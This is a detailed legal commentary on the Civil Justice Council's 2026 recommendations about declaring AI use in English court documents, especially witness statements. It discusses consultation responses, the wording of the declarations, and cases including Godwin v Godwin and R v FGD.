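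Both sides said their approach would reduce satellite litigation. The Association of Costs Lawyers thought a declaration would help prevent disputes over incorrect or overly wordy legal arguments. APIL thought it would cause disputes about AI use. Neither produced figures, and each may be right about a different kind of dispute. For pleadings and skeletons, APIL's prediction seems more likely, because an opponent who wants to cause trouble can always question whether a declaration is complete, and declaring that AI was used doesn't correct a bad legal argument.

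The Association also raised confidentiality. All the members who responded to its survey were concerned about the risk of putting confidential papers through language models. The Association wanted the declaration to bind every signatory to the same data protection obligation. But by the time a lawyer signs a court document, any confidential papers have already gone into the tool. A regulator's rule on which tools lawyers may use would apply before then.

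The strongest case is therefore for the narrow declaration the Bar Council was prepared to accept, in which the lawyer certifies that they have checked the references. If every lawyer had to give it, however they did their research, it would avoid most of the problem of defining AI. It would also have required the lawyers in *Ayinde* either to do the checks or to make a specific false statement. But it would add another standard sentence to thousands of documents from honest lawyers, and the lawyers most likely to ignore their duty to check are also the most likely to sign without reading.

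### The final recommendation and the lawyer's name

The group decided against a general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents. According to Local Government Lawyer, the group concluded that legal representatives should remain responsible for the accuracy and reliability of these documents under their existing professional obligations.

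The group had proposed this outcome before anyone responded, so the responses did not cause it. At most, the support the CJC reported over the summer made the group more confident. The outcome matches what the Bar Council and APIL wanted. It rejects the Association of Costs Lawyers' main request and, for these documents, gives the Law Society no new disclosure obligation.

The principle that a lawyer takes responsibility clearly survived, but the coverage does not establish whether naming the lawyer on the document remains a formal condition or whether the group came to treat it as part of lawyers' ordinary duties. Legal Futures sets out the February proposal, including the condition, and then says that the final report "maintained that position". But the passage it quotes in support is about regulation starting with legal representatives and their regulators, and does not mention a name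 on the document. Local Government Lawyer and Carolino do not mention the condition either.

Whether a document names an individual or only a firm could matter when several people work on it. A trainee may prepare a first draft with AI, a solicitor may revise it and a barrister may settle the final text. A named individual gives the judge someone to question and the regulator someone to investigate, while a firm's name is less precise. In February the group asked whether a firm's name might be enough on witness statements not meant for trial, but it did not ask this about pleadings or skeletons.

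### From professional guidance to joint guidance

In February the group said that guidance was "a matter for the appropriate professional bodies". By October it was more specific, saying that the SRA, the Bar Standards Board (BSB) and the Legal Services Board "should explore the possibility of devising and issuing joint guidance", as quoted by Legal Futures. It also said they should ensure that professional training requirements, including any compulsory ethics training they introduce in future, include suitable guidance on responsible AI use.

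The change from professional bodies to regulators matters because the BSB and the SRA enforce the codes of conduct, while the Bar Council and the Law Society represent their professions and can advise their members. The Bar Council's guidance, last updated in November 2025, tells barristers to understand the technological process behind a tool before deciding whether they can properly use it. In its response, the Bar Council said that the BSB was also aiming to provide specific rules on AI. A barrister who breaks a BSB rule may face disciplinary action.

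Joint guidance would also help because solicitors and barristers often work on the same pleading. If the SRA and the BSB expected different checks, each lawyer might assume that the other had done them. The Association of Costs Lawyers had asked for a common approach across all the regulators, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the group wanted the regulators to promote a consistent approach. The coverage does not credit the Association with the idea.

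The Law Society's influence is just as hard to establish. It had asked the SRA for "urgent" guidance and stressed training, and the October recommendation covers both. It has also continued to issue its own advice. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reported eight days before the final report that firms may need a client's consent to use AI in some situations, and that firms charging by the hour should not bill for the time a task would have taken without AI. Clients need this protection, but the advice does not help a judge decide whether to trust a skeleton argument.

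The training recommendation does the most to address the judges' complaint in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was not enough, because a lawyer can overlook a guidance note more easily than a compulsory course. The planned practice direction would also remind lawyers of the sanctions. However, the group asked the regulators only to explore the possibility of joint guidance. The CJC cannot order them to issue any, and none of the three accounts of the final report gives a deadline for their response.

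## Witnesses of fact: who must declare and what they must say

In its interim report of February 2026, the CJC's working group proposed that the lawyer who had helped to prepare a trial witness statement should declare that AI had not generated its content. In June, the group was not sure that the courts needed a declaration at all. Its final report, in October, proposed that the witness should make the declaration instead, in different words and apparently for more kinds of statement.

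### The witness's own words

At a civil trial in England and Wales, a witness's written statement normally replaces answers to questions from their own side's barrister. The opposing barrister can then cross-examine the witness on it. Since a solicitor usually writes the statement after an interview, the evidence can easily sound like the solicitor.

Paragraph 18 of PD 32, the general safeguard against this, requires a statement to be in the witness's own words, if practicable. The Civil Justice Council's group thought that lawyers comply with it when they write down what the witness tells them, as is common practice. The group also quoted the 2025 edition of the White Book, a civil procedure commentary that most litigators use. Its editors knew of no specific guidance on generative AI in witness statements, but thought that the emphasis on own words and personal knowledge "generally appears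 to preclude any use of generative AI in drafting them".

If the editors are right, a solicitor who lets a chatbot write a witness's evidence is already breaking the rules. A declaration would not change those rules, but it would require someone to confirm in writing that they had followed them.

Trial statements in the Business and Property Courts must meet stricter rules in PD 57AC, which the law firm CMS describes as reinforcing PD 32. The lawyer must avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answers ("The van pulled out without looking, didn't it?"). The lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting" the statement, but must base it on the record or notes of what the witness said and not go beyond them. The witness confirms that the statement is their own recollection in their own words. A lawyer who helped to prepare it signs a certificate that it complies with the practice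 direction.

PD 32 has no equivalent of the lawyer's certificate, but a judge can extend the stricter regime to a particular case. CMS reports that this happened in *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 case on AI and witness evidence.

The rules assume that a person takes down the witness's words. According to the Civil Justice Council, someone had suggested that a lawyer who used AI for this, even only to transcribe, might breach PD 57AC. The group did not decide the point, saying only that the relationship between the lawyer's permitted role and the use of AI "bears examination".

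### The February scheme

The group divided witness statements into three classes: statements not for trial, trial statements under PD 57AC, and all other trial statements. It believed that the distinction between trial and non-trial statements existed in every civil court, although only PD 57AC set it out formally.

Witness statements not intended for trial usually support an application made during a case, such as a request for more time or for an order freezing someone's assets. The group saw little reason to treat them differently from pleadings and skeleton arguments. It proposed no further rules, provided that the statement named the legal representative (or perhaps only the firm) responsible for preparing it. It also consulted on an alternative requiring lawyers to declare their use of AI in these statements, possibly with exceptions for checking grammar, transcribing, or helping to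 draft sections that summarise background facts or the history of the proceedings.

The group was much stricter about trial statements. It thought AI had hardly any place in writing their substance, except to transcribe what the witness had said. It therefore proposed a declaration that AI had not been used to generate the statement's content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence".

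The list in the middle of that sentence matters because it covers changes to existing text. Suppose a builder tells a solicitor, "I don't remember being shown the drawings." The solicitor types this into a draft, and an AI tool changes it to "I was never shown the drawings." The tool has strengthened the evidence, so the solicitor could not truthfully sign the declaration, even though they could argue that the tool generated nothing because the sentence was already there.

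The group wanted trial witness statements to carry the same declaration in and outside the Business and Property Courts. Reed Smith's *A(I) believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains that the declaration would supplement PD 57AC in those courts. Elsewhere, an amendment to Part 32 would require the lawyer to include it alongside the witness's statement of truth. The group could not propose extending all of PD 57AC to every civil court, but was prepared to extend this one aspect of the lawyer's duty to certify.

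For cases outside PD 57AC, the Civil Justice Council's draft called for the declaration "if AI has been used, other than for transcription". Under a literal reading, a lawyer who had used no AI would declare nothing, and the opponent could not tell that lawyer from one who had ignored the rule. The consultation question left out the condition, so the Council probably meant every represented party's trial statements to carry the declaration.

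A more serious weakness was that the declaration was hard to check. The group pointed out that AI-assisted statements might mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews. PD 57AC assumes that the lawyer has a record to draft from, but for other trial statements the group proposed the declaration without requiring lawyers to keep such a record.

### What the consultees answered

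The Bar Council agreed with the declaration for both classes of trial statement. It worried that an AI-generated statement might not be in the witness's own words, or might contain factual assertions the witness would not have volunteered. It said most of the relevant tools enhance text and suggest what the user should write, which it thought was inconsistent with the purpose of a trial statement and with the rule against leading questions.

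But the Bar Council saw no "principled justification" for covering only trial statements. It wanted the same prohibition on AI to cover any part of a non-trial statement that deals with a disputed or potentially disputed fact, and any declaration to apply to witness statements "across the board".

This is a good argument, because judges usually decide applications before trial on the written statements, without hearing the witnesses. The February scheme therefore put the extra safeguard on trial statements, which a barrister can test by cross-examination, and left it off the statements that usually go untested. An order made on untested statements, such as one freezing a bank account, can ruin a business long before any trial. But many non-trial statements are routine, such as a solicitor's explanation of why a report will be three weeks late, and a declaration about AI would not help a judge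 much with those.

The Bar Council's answers are not quite consistent on routine cases. A solicitor who had AI summarise an undisputed history of the proceedings would comply with the prohibition the Bar Council wanted, since nothing in the summary is in dispute, but could not truthfully declare that AI had not generated any of the content. A declaration for all statements would need different wording or an exception for such material.

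The Bar Council also did not ask, in its answers on witness statements, for the witness to sign the declaration instead of the lawyer. It objected to letting "a witness" use generative AI to prepare a statement, so it was considering witnesses' own use as well as lawyers', but it did not propose what the group recommended in October.

APIL, the personal injury lawyers' association, opposed the declaration but agreed with most of the reasoning behind it. According to Legal Futures, it accepted that trial statements should always be in the witness's own words, and that AI "should be limited to basic functions such as correcting grammar or spelling". It also recognised a risk that AI could "essentially redraft a claimant's entire words", but was concerned about requiring anyone to declare that AI had not generated content.

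One of APIL's concerns was how the documents that witnesses rely on for their statements had been generated. In an injury claim, for example, a claimant may check the dates of hospital appointments against a letter that a hospital's AI system drafted. Neither the claimant nor the solicitor used AI to write the statement, and they may not know that it was used for the letter. An honest person might still hesitate over a declaration that mentions AI and content in the same sentence.

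The Law Society's view on witnesses is less clear. According to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*, it called for clearer guidance on AI in a long list of court documents, including witness statements. It also wanted lawyers to disclose AI use in prescribed circumstances. These positions are compatible with a declaration on every witness statement but do not amount to a request for one. The Association of Costs Lawyers in effect requested this, because it wanted a declaration on every court document.

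These bodies' views varied widely, but mostly about the declaration. The Bar Council and APIL both wanted AI kept away from the substance of a witness's evidence.

### The doubts in the June update

The CJC said in its June update that respondents held "different views" on whether witness statements needed extra safeguards or disclosure requirements, Legal Futures reported. But it described "the authenticity, integrity and personal recollection of the witness" as a consistent theme in the responses. It also reported the concern that AI might change evidence in ways that "may not be immediately apparent".

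The group then questioned whether these problems were new. It said many of the concerns "intersect with existing principles governing the preparation and testing of evidence". Solicitors could already embellish a witness's account without AI. The courts had statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination to deal with this, and the group said it needed to consider carefully whether these were sufficient. It was also exploring whether any form of disclosure would improve the administration of justice or merely complicate it, according to Local Government Lawyer.

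In February the group thought a declaration was consistent with the aims of PD 57AC and would reinforce the importance of witnesses using their own words. Four months later it asked whether a declaration was worth having. Disagreement among respondents seems to have contributed to this hesitation, because the CJC reported it when introducing the question. The update does not name the respondents who thought the existing safeguards were enough, but APIL's published position was close to that view.

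The doubt was reasonable, but each of the three safeguards has a gap when AI is used. A statement of truth confirms that the witness believes the facts. The builder who reads "I was never shown the drawings" may well believe it by the time he signs, particularly if he trusts his solicitor's drafting. He would then be honestly signing a statement that is more definite than his memory.

Disclosure is unlikely to expose the change, since a party can normally keep its solicitor's interview notes and draft statements confidential under legal professional privilege. The opponent then has nothing to compare the finished statement with.

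Cross-examination is the best of the three. A barrister who asks the builder how he can be so sure may well uncover his original doubt. But the barrister has to suspect something first, and fluent prose is weak evidence of AI because solicitors have always tidied up their witnesses' English. Cross-examination also comes late. Most civil claims never reach trial, and the other side may already have decided to settle because of the statement.

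### The October declaration

In the final report, the group recommended a declaration after all. A witness of fact would declare that nobody had prepared the statement using an AI tool that has "generated or influenced its substantive content", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
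| Who declares | The legal representative who helped to prepare the statement | The witness |
| Which statements | Trial statements | Statements by witnesses of fact, with no reported limit to trial |
| What they deny | Use of AI to generate the content, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence | That an AI tool generated or influenced the substantive content |
| Effect on AI tools | No named tool banned, but no AI drafting of the evidence | No tool banned; the effect on the content decides |

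The February declaration was about what somebody had used AI for. A solicitor who used AI only to format a statement could have signed that declaration truthfully, even if the tool had dropped a sentence without the solicitor noticing. The October declaration would be wrong for the same statement because the missing sentence has changed the substance, though the witness may sign it in good faith.

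The February text expressly ruled out rephrasing, but the October text may allow it. AI might conceivably rephrase a sentence without influencing its substantive content, and the witness could then sign the declaration. I doubt the group meant to allow this, because its stated purpose was to keep evidence in the witness's own words. The press accounts do not mention the five verbs from February, so the practice direction's promised guidance on preparing witness statements may have to clarify whether rephrasing is allowed.

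The new wording probably makes APIL's problem worse, because it is much easier to argue that an AI-drafted hospital letter influenced the content of a claimant's statement than that it generated that content.

Neither version would ban a particular product, and Carolino reports that the group said so explicitly about the October declaration. The February proposal was close to a ban in practice, since a lawyer who had used AI to draft the evidence could not have filed a compliant statement. The Bar Council called it a prohibition. The October declaration would have the same effect on any use of AI that influences the substance of the statement. Unlike an expert, the witness could not declare that AI influenced the statement and explain how.

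### Statements that lawyers sign themselves

Under the October scheme, statements that a legal representative both prepares and signs would not need the declaration, unless the lawyer gives the statement as a witness of fact, Legal Futures reports. Without the signature requirement, the exemption would leave very little for the declaration to cover, because solicitors prepare most witness statements.

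A solicitor applying for more time to serve a defence might sign a statement setting out the correspondence so far, having used an AI tool to help summarise it. The exemption would apply, and the solicitor would answer for the statement under the usual professional duties. But if the parties disagreed about whether they had settled the case at a meeting the solicitor attended, the solicitor's statement about what people said there would be ordinary evidence of fact. The solicitor would then have to make the same declaration as any other witness.

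Many statements fall between these two. A solicitor's statement about delay may include something the solicitor did and knows at first hand, such as "I telephoned the defendant's solicitors on Monday and they refused to agree." It would be odd if one such line brought the whole document under the declaration, but also odd if a solicitor could avoid the declaration by placing disputed first-hand evidence within a procedural history. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee will have to decide which of these statements need the declaration when it drafts the practice direction.

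### Whether the trial distinction survived

The final report seems to have dropped the February distinction between trial and non-trial statements, although the press accounts do not say so directly. Local Government Lawyer and Carolino both say the declaration is for witnesses of fact, without limiting it to trials.

The exemption for lawyers also suggests that the October declaration applies to more than trial statements. Lawyers nearly always make their own statements for applications before trial, so the February scheme did not cover those statements. If the October declaration applied only to trial statements, the group would hardly have needed a separate exemption for lawyers, who seldom sign a trial statement except as witnesses of fact.

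Some evidence supports the opposite reading. Legal Futures summarises the February scheme, including its limit to trial statements, and then says the final report "maintained that position". Its story on the June update also said the CJC would keep exploring transparency for trial statements and would not extend it to other documents. But the passages it quoted from the update refer to witness statements generally, and the October story describes the declaration without mentioning trials, so "maintained that position" is probably a loose summary.

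If the limit has gone, the declaration now covers a business owner's statement in support of a freezing order as well as their evidence at trial. The group would have replaced a test based on the statement's purpose with one based on whose evidence it contains. The result matches what the Bar Council wanted for disputed facts, and avoids most of the pointless declarations that its version would have required from solicitors. None of the three accounts of the final report credits the Bar Council with the change.

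### Whether lawyers would certify anything

The final report also seems to have dropped the lawyer's declaration about AI. Carolino describes the declarations for witnesses of fact and experts, then writes that the report otherwise "opposed introducing declarations regarding AI use". Neither Legal Futures nor Local Government Lawyer mentions a certificate from the lawyer who helped the witness.

The existing certificate under PD 57AC is separate from the new declaration, and the group is not reported to have wanted to change it. In the Business and Property Courts, a lawyer would therefore still certify that a trial statement complies with the practice direction, and the witness would make the new declaration. In an ordinary county court claim, only the witness would sign anything about how the statement was written.

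That is a loss, because the lawyer knows how the statement was drafted and the witness may not. Many solicitors interview a witness by video call, have software summarise the interview, and draft the statement from the summary. The witness sees a neat document some days later. Unless the solicitor explains what the software did, the witness can honestly but wrongly declare that AI had no influence on the content.

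The February scheme had the reverse problem. A lawyer can vouch for the firm's software but may not know that the witness used a chatbot to write six pages of recollections before the first interview. The October declaration at least makes the witness consider whether they used AI in this way, which only they are certain to know.

Requiring both the witness and the solicitor to sign would cover most of what either could miss, but the group evidently preferred a single declaration. The solicitor's knowledge still matters under the October scheme. A solicitor who knows that AI shaped a statement cannot properly let the witness declare the opposite, since solicitors must not mislead the court. However, this safeguard depends on the solicitor remembering to raise the subject, and a certificate would have been a more reliable reminder.

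Making the witness sign has one clear advantage for an opponent, whose barrister can cross-examine the witness about the declaration at trial ("Did you use ChatGPT before you spoke to your solicitor?"). It is difficult to question the other side's solicitor about a certificate. None of the published responses described here called for the change of signatory, so it can't be shown to have come from the consultation.

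### Why the group recommended a declaration after all

The group's reason, as quoted by Legal Futures, was "to secure the integrity of the witness's evidence" and to make sure that witnesses give evidence "in their own words". Carolino likewise gives integrity as the reason for treating witnesses of fact differently from lawyers who sign their own statements.

This does not really answer the question from June, which was whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination did enough to protect the principle that evidence should be in the witness's own words. Everyone already agreed on that principle, and PD 32 already required it. The press accounts do not report why the group came to think these safeguards were inadequate, or what further work persuaded it.

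A plausible explanation is that the existing safeguards apply after the witness has signed, when an AI tool's changes are hardest to find, while a declaration has its main effect earlier. A solicitor who has to show the declaration to a witness will probably ask how the witness wrote their notes, and may reconsider using the firm's own drafting software. The declaration adds one sentence to a document that already ends with a formal statement. That small burden also fits the group's decision to drop the idea of naming tools or describing how anyone used them, which would have required more work and given the parties more to argue about.

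The responses may have helped shape the final declaration. In June the CJC reported that respondents consistently stressed the integrity of evidence, and in October the group gave integrity as its reason. But the group had already relied on the "own words" principle in February, before anybody responded, so the similarity is weak evidence that the responses influenced it. It is safer to attribute the delay to the consultation, since the group went from a firm proposal to an open question after reading the responses, and then proposed a different declaration.

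### The New South Wales model

The February wording almost certainly came from Australia. The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, prohibits using the technology to generate the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements and character references. It also prohibits "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" a witness's evidence, according to *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (QLS Proctor, Queensland Law Society, 2026). The February wording uses the same five verbs in the same order, and the CJC's group summarised the practice note in its interim report.

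The practice note goes further than either English version because it contains an explicit prohibition. The statement that AI was not used confirms that the parties have obeyed it. The English group proposed only the statement, leaving the prohibition to be implied by the own-words rule and the ban on signing false declarations.

The October scheme is closer to New South Wales than the February one was in two respects. The Civil Justice Council's summary of the New South Wales practice note places the statement in the witness's own affidavit or statement, and mentions no limit to trials. The wording of the October declaration, however, has moved further from the Australian text. An English witness would have to judge whether AI had "influenced" the substance, while a witness in New South Wales can go through a list of specific things that AI must not have done. The list is easier for solicitors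 to apply, but the English test is broader and can catch influence that nobody thought to list.

Other Australian courts take different approaches. QLS Proctor reports that in Victoria, and in the Federal Circuit and Family Court, a statement must contain what the witness personally knows, in the witness's own words. This is close to what PD 32 already requires. The Federal Court requires disclosure where AI has summarised or analysed material that a witness relies on. A finance director who reads an AI summary of 2,000 emails before giving a statement would have to disclose the summary in the Federal Court. In England, the director would have to decide whether the summary had influenced the evidence, and could sign the declaration only if it had not.

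## When AI counts as having influenced a witness statement

To sign the October declaration, a witness has to know what an AI tool did and decide whether it "influenced" the substance of the statement. Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino report no worked examples from the final report. The Civil Justice Council's February paper gives more detail, but about a declaration the lawyer would have signed.

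### Five common uses

The comparison below of the two versions concerns a trial statement that a solicitor helped to prepare. The February answers marked "interim report" come from the group itself. The February answer marked "inference" and all the October answers apply the reported wording to situations that the press accounts do not mention.

| Use of AI | Could the lawyer sign the February declaration? | Could the witness sign the October declaration? (all inference) |
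|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcription of the interview | Yes (interim report) | Yes, if the transcript is accurate |
| Grammar correction | Unclear (interim report) | Yes, unless a correction changes the meaning |
| First draft made from interview notes | No (interim report) | Probably not |
| Chatbot summary of old emails, read before the interview | Probably (inference) | Unclear |
| Chatbot asked to make the account clearer | No (interim report) | Only if the substance stays the same |

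The February paper exempted transcription regardless of its accuracy. None of the press accounts mentions such an exemption in October, so accuracy now matters. Suppose a witness says "it was, I want to say, nine o'clock", and the software changes this to "it was nine o'clock". The software has removed the witness's doubt and so has arguably influenced the evidence. An advantage of judging the finished statement is that if the witness notices and restores the doubt before signing, the statement is accurate and the declaration is true.

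The February scheme exempted grammar correction in general but left it unclear whether the exemption applied under PD 57AC. Reed Smith read the proposal as exempting grammar checks.

Under the October wording, most but not all corrections would be harmless. A witness whose first language is not English might write, "The foreman said he check the ladder." A grammar tool could correct this to "he had checked the ladder" or "he would check the ladder", which could lead to opposite results in a claim about a fall.

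The February declaration clearly ruled out using AI to write a first draft from interview notes. Under the October version, a solicitor could argue that every fact came from the notes and the tool supplied only the prose. This argument is weak because the tool also leaves out remarks when it turns an hour of conversation into four pages. Rewriting the draft would help, but the tool's selection of topics could easily remain.

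AI is already being used to prepare witness statements. CMS reports that Garfield Law, the AI-based firm, won a trial in May 2026 over a freelancer's unpaid fees, and that its system had prepared them for the case. The firm takes only small claims, worth up to £10,000, where the requirements for statements are looser. The press accounts do not cover whether the new declaration would apply to small claims. If it did, Garfield would probably have to change how it prepares evidence.

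The email summary is the hardest of the five cases. The February proposal would have required the lawyer to declare that AI had not generated the statement's content, and a summary that the witness read beforehand is not part of the statement.

Suppose a shop manager reads in a chatbot's summary of three-year-old emails that she complained to a supplier in March. She then says so at the interview. She may remember the complaint or only the summary, and she probably cannot tell which.

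According to Legal Futures, the witness declares that nobody prepared the statement "through the use of" an AI tool that influenced it. A narrow reading would exclude the AI summary of the emails, because the manager read it before work on the statement began. A broader reading would include it, because witnesses prepare partly by reading old documents. The broader reading fits the purpose better, since a wrong date in the summary would end up in her evidence. She would be safer reading the emails instead of the summary.

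Asking a chatbot to make an account clearer would have ruled out the February declaration, which expressly covered rephrasing. Under the October proposals, it depends on what the chatbot changed. A tenant might write that the boiler "was on and off for a bit after Christmas", and the chatbot might return "the boiler failed repeatedly in January". The chatbot's version is clearer, but the tenant did not say "repeatedly" or "January". Asking for clarity can lead a chatbot to replace vague words with definite ones, and people are often vague because they do not remember.

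### The criticism of "influenced"

Within days of the final report, lawyers told Law360 that uncertainty about the meaning of "influencing" could complicate the safeguards, because even routine preparation and research might be covered.

AI research could influence a witness statement, in an ordinary sense of the word, even if the witness never uses an AI tool. For example, a solicitor might ask a research tool what a claimant must prove in a claim for a defective product, and turn the answer into a list of interview questions. The witness answers truthfully in their own words, but the statement covers the topics on the list, and a different list would have produced a different statement.

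Solicitors influence statements in this way all the time. In *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) point out that lawyers break no rule if they review a draft and suggest further matters for the witness to cover. Dolan and Hill treat this as normal help, provided that the contents remain the witness's own uninfluenced evidence. A literal reading of the October declaration would therefore let a solicitor suggest a topic but stop the witness from signing if software had suggested the same one.

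The final report, written before the criticism appeared, contains a partial answer. According to Legal Futures, the group was concerned with how AI affects a statement, whichever tool someone used. A solicitor therefore need not worry merely because the firm's word processor includes AI, or because a witness used ChatGPT to check a spelling.

A solicitor can check whether AI has changed the substance of a witness statement if there is an earlier record to compare it with. The solicitor can compare a transcript with the recording, a corrected paragraph with the original, or an AI draft with the interview notes. If the substance matches, the witness can sign with some confidence.

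Looking at the result works badly for the email summary and the list of questions, because the only earlier version is the witness's memory, which the AI may already have affected. It also doesn't settle how remote an influence can be before it stops counting. The critics are right about this, and the problem is likely to arise often because people increasingly read AI summaries they didn't ask for.

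The February wording also left room for doubt. In the summer, CMS predicted that, without very clear guidance, the meaning of "generating content" would attract scrutiny. The Law Society had asked for interim court guidance to define "producing" a witness statement with AI. Dolan and Hill suggest amending the statement of truth so that the signer confirms the statement is their own and AI did not produce it. "Produced" is narrower than "influenced". The shop manager could sign that version without much thought, but so could the tenant, who typed the first account of the boiler and might feel that the rest was only polishing.

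The planned practice direction is due to include guidance on preparing witness statements, which could remove much of the uncertainty. The most useful step would be to limit "influenced" to AI output that someone put into the statement or showed to the witness. That definition would cover the email summary but not the list of questions. Without such a limit, cautious solicitors may advise witnesses not to sign, and opponents will be able to argue over what the word covers, making the satellite litigation that APIL (2026) feared more likely.

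### *Godwin v Godwin*

The High Court faced a similar problem in *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), while the rules were still under discussion. Two brothers, both without lawyers, disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. His Honour Judge Klein heard the case in Leeds on 14 and 15 April, starting on the day the CJC's consultation closed.

Jason Godwin, the defendant, and his former wife each gave a witness statement. According to CMS, the statements mentioned limited help from a "digital assistant" with grammar, spelling and presentation. Both witnesses said that they had written and uploaded their own first drafts, and that the assistant, ChatGPT, had not added, removed or rearranged any words, which would have limited it to little more than correcting spelling and punctuation.

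The judge could not check this because the court did not have the first drafts. He also saw no good reason for using ChatGPT, since both witnesses seemed to him sophisticated people who could have used the checker in Word. The sentence meant to tell the court how little AI had done included the phrase "digital assistant". The judge found the witnesses' explanation of that phrase unsatisfactory, since people do not normally describe an AI tool that way, and he could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed it.

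The judge could not be sure how the witnesses had used ChatGPT or whether the statements were in their own words, as the court had ordered under PD 57AC. He was therefore cautious about how much weight to give their evidence. CMS and Reed Smith do not report that he excluded the statements or found that ChatGPT had changed the evidence.

The October declaration would have made little difference. If the two witnesses believed what they told the judge, they could have signed it, and he would still have needed the drafts to test it. The February version would not have applied, because a lawyer had to sign it.

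*Godwin v Godwin*, a note on the case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, raises the question of whether the outcome might have been different if the parties had had lawyers in court. On the AI point, a lawyer could at least have told them to save their drafts. QLS Proctor similarly advises Australian solicitors who use a chatbot to tidy a witness's account to keep the first draft, in case they later have to show that the chatbot made nothing up.

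### *R v FGD*

The complainant in the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) used AI at a later stage, to prepare for questions in court. The case came from a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, where the complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time. Overnight the complainant found screenshots that might answer the point. The judge, Recorder Hay, ordered a full download of the phone at the defence's request.

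The download revealed two documents containing a summary of the complainant's account of the night and 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had put material into AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that it had. Nobody knew what prompts the complainant had used.

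The Recorder decided that this was coaching and that the defendant could no longer have a fair trial. He stayed the proceedings, which stopped the prosecution. The defence had argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from what someone else had supplied.

On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and ordered a retrial. The judges regarded a stay as a last resort, and could not tell what lesser steps the Recorder had considered. The prosecution had suggested several, such as allowing the defence more time to investigate, or giving the jury the documents and recalling the complainant for more questions.

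Two facts made a fair trial possible. The complainant's main evidence was a recorded police interview, apparently given some years before the trial and long before any use of AI, so the coaching could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. There was also a complete written record of the AI's suggestions. Human coaches usually work in private, and a court may never learn exactly what they told the witness.

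Despite the reversal, the court did not approve of what the complainant did, and said that witnesses on both sides "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence. In an extreme case, a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. Complainants in sexual cases might also expose themselves to a much more intrusive search of their online activity and make personal information public.

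The judgment is about criminal trials, but the court said that witness training is "forbidden in all jurisdictions". *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), an article by the law firm Bristows, also considers that the judgment has implications beyond criminal cases.

The reassuring part of *FGD* applies less well to civil cases. A civil witness usually has not given a recorded police interview. Their main evidence is the written statement, which a solicitor may prepare years after the events. If the witness talks the case through with a chatbot first, the AI may affect all of their evidence.

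The CJC's declaration does not cover everything that happened in *FGD*. A witness who signs an honest statement and later rehearses answers with a chatbot has not made a false declaration, because the statement was already finished. The ban on coaching still applies, but the witness would not have signed anything about it.

### How a wrong declaration would come to light

In *Godwin* the witnesses volunteered that they had used a digital assistant, and in *FGD* the defence found the documents while looking for something else. Neither is a reliable way to catch a false declaration. One may well go undetected if the witness says nothing about AI and nobody examines their phone.

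Chat histories are the most direct evidence of AI's influence, if the opponent can get them. Legal professional privilege usually protects drafts and communications with a solicitor. However, CMS reports a 2026 comment by the Upper Tribunal, in an immigration case, that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT waives privilege. The High Court does not have to follow the tribunal, but a barrister who suspects that a witness drafted a statement with a public chatbot now has an argument for asking to see the conversation.

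A statement's language can also reveal that AI was used. Dolan and Hill describe *R v Gibson*, a criminal appeal from September 2026 in which a police officer had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot. The officer asked for the "most impactful" victim personal statement possible and told it to aim for the highest sentence. The sentencing judge recognised the result as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had given in the interview, including that the attacker wore a balaclava. The appeal judges called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" but found that the statement had not increased the sentence.

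*Gibson* also weakens the argument that an AI draft adds nothing if it sticks to the notes. Copilot drew on the victim's own interview and still produced advocacy. But the officer's instructions were extreme. A solicitor who asks for a plain, neutral draft will get text that is much harder to recognise as AI-written, and judges who rely on style to detect AI will sometimes suspect a witness who simply writes formally.

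Cross-examination could expose a less obvious change. A barrister might ask the tenant what "repeatedly" meant, how many times the boiler failed and on which days. If the tenant cannot answer, or says "I don't think I'd have put it like that", the judge has a reason to doubt the sentence and probably the declaration too.

### What could follow

The mildest consequence is that the judge treats the evidence with caution, as in *Godwin*. By contrast, Bristows reports that in *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, a 2026 High Court case, the judge rejected all of one claimant's evidence, including his witness statement, after he received live coaching during cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone. This misconduct was far more blatant than using a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, but the case confirms that a civil court can reject all of a witness's evidence, not just the coached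 answers.

A witness who knowingly signs a false declaration also risks proceedings for contempt of court. If the declaration forms part of the witness statement, the statement of truth should cover it like any other assertion of fact. A witness is in contempt only if they had no honest belief that the declaration was true, so one who misunderstood "influenced" should be safe from punishment. The word's vagueness would also make a dishonest witness harder to punish, because they could say they thought the tool had only improved the wording.

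An honest witness can still look unreliable if AI changes his wording and he doesn't notice. Suppose a warehouse worker tells his solicitor on a video call that a fire alarm "might have been going". The firm's software drafts his statement as "the alarm was sounding". He reads it on his phone a week later, misses the change and signs, declaring that AI did not influence the substance. At trial he says again that the alarm might have been going. The opposing barrister reads his statement back to him, and he appears to be changing his story.

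Perhaps nobody in the courtroom will realise that software caused the contradiction. If the solicitor kept a recording of the call, the worker's side can use it to explain the contradiction, although it may have to give up privilege in the recording. Without a recording, the worker has only his word, as the witnesses in *Godwin* had. The judge may accept that he made an honest mistake and still put less weight on his evidence, because there is still doubt about whose words are in the statement.

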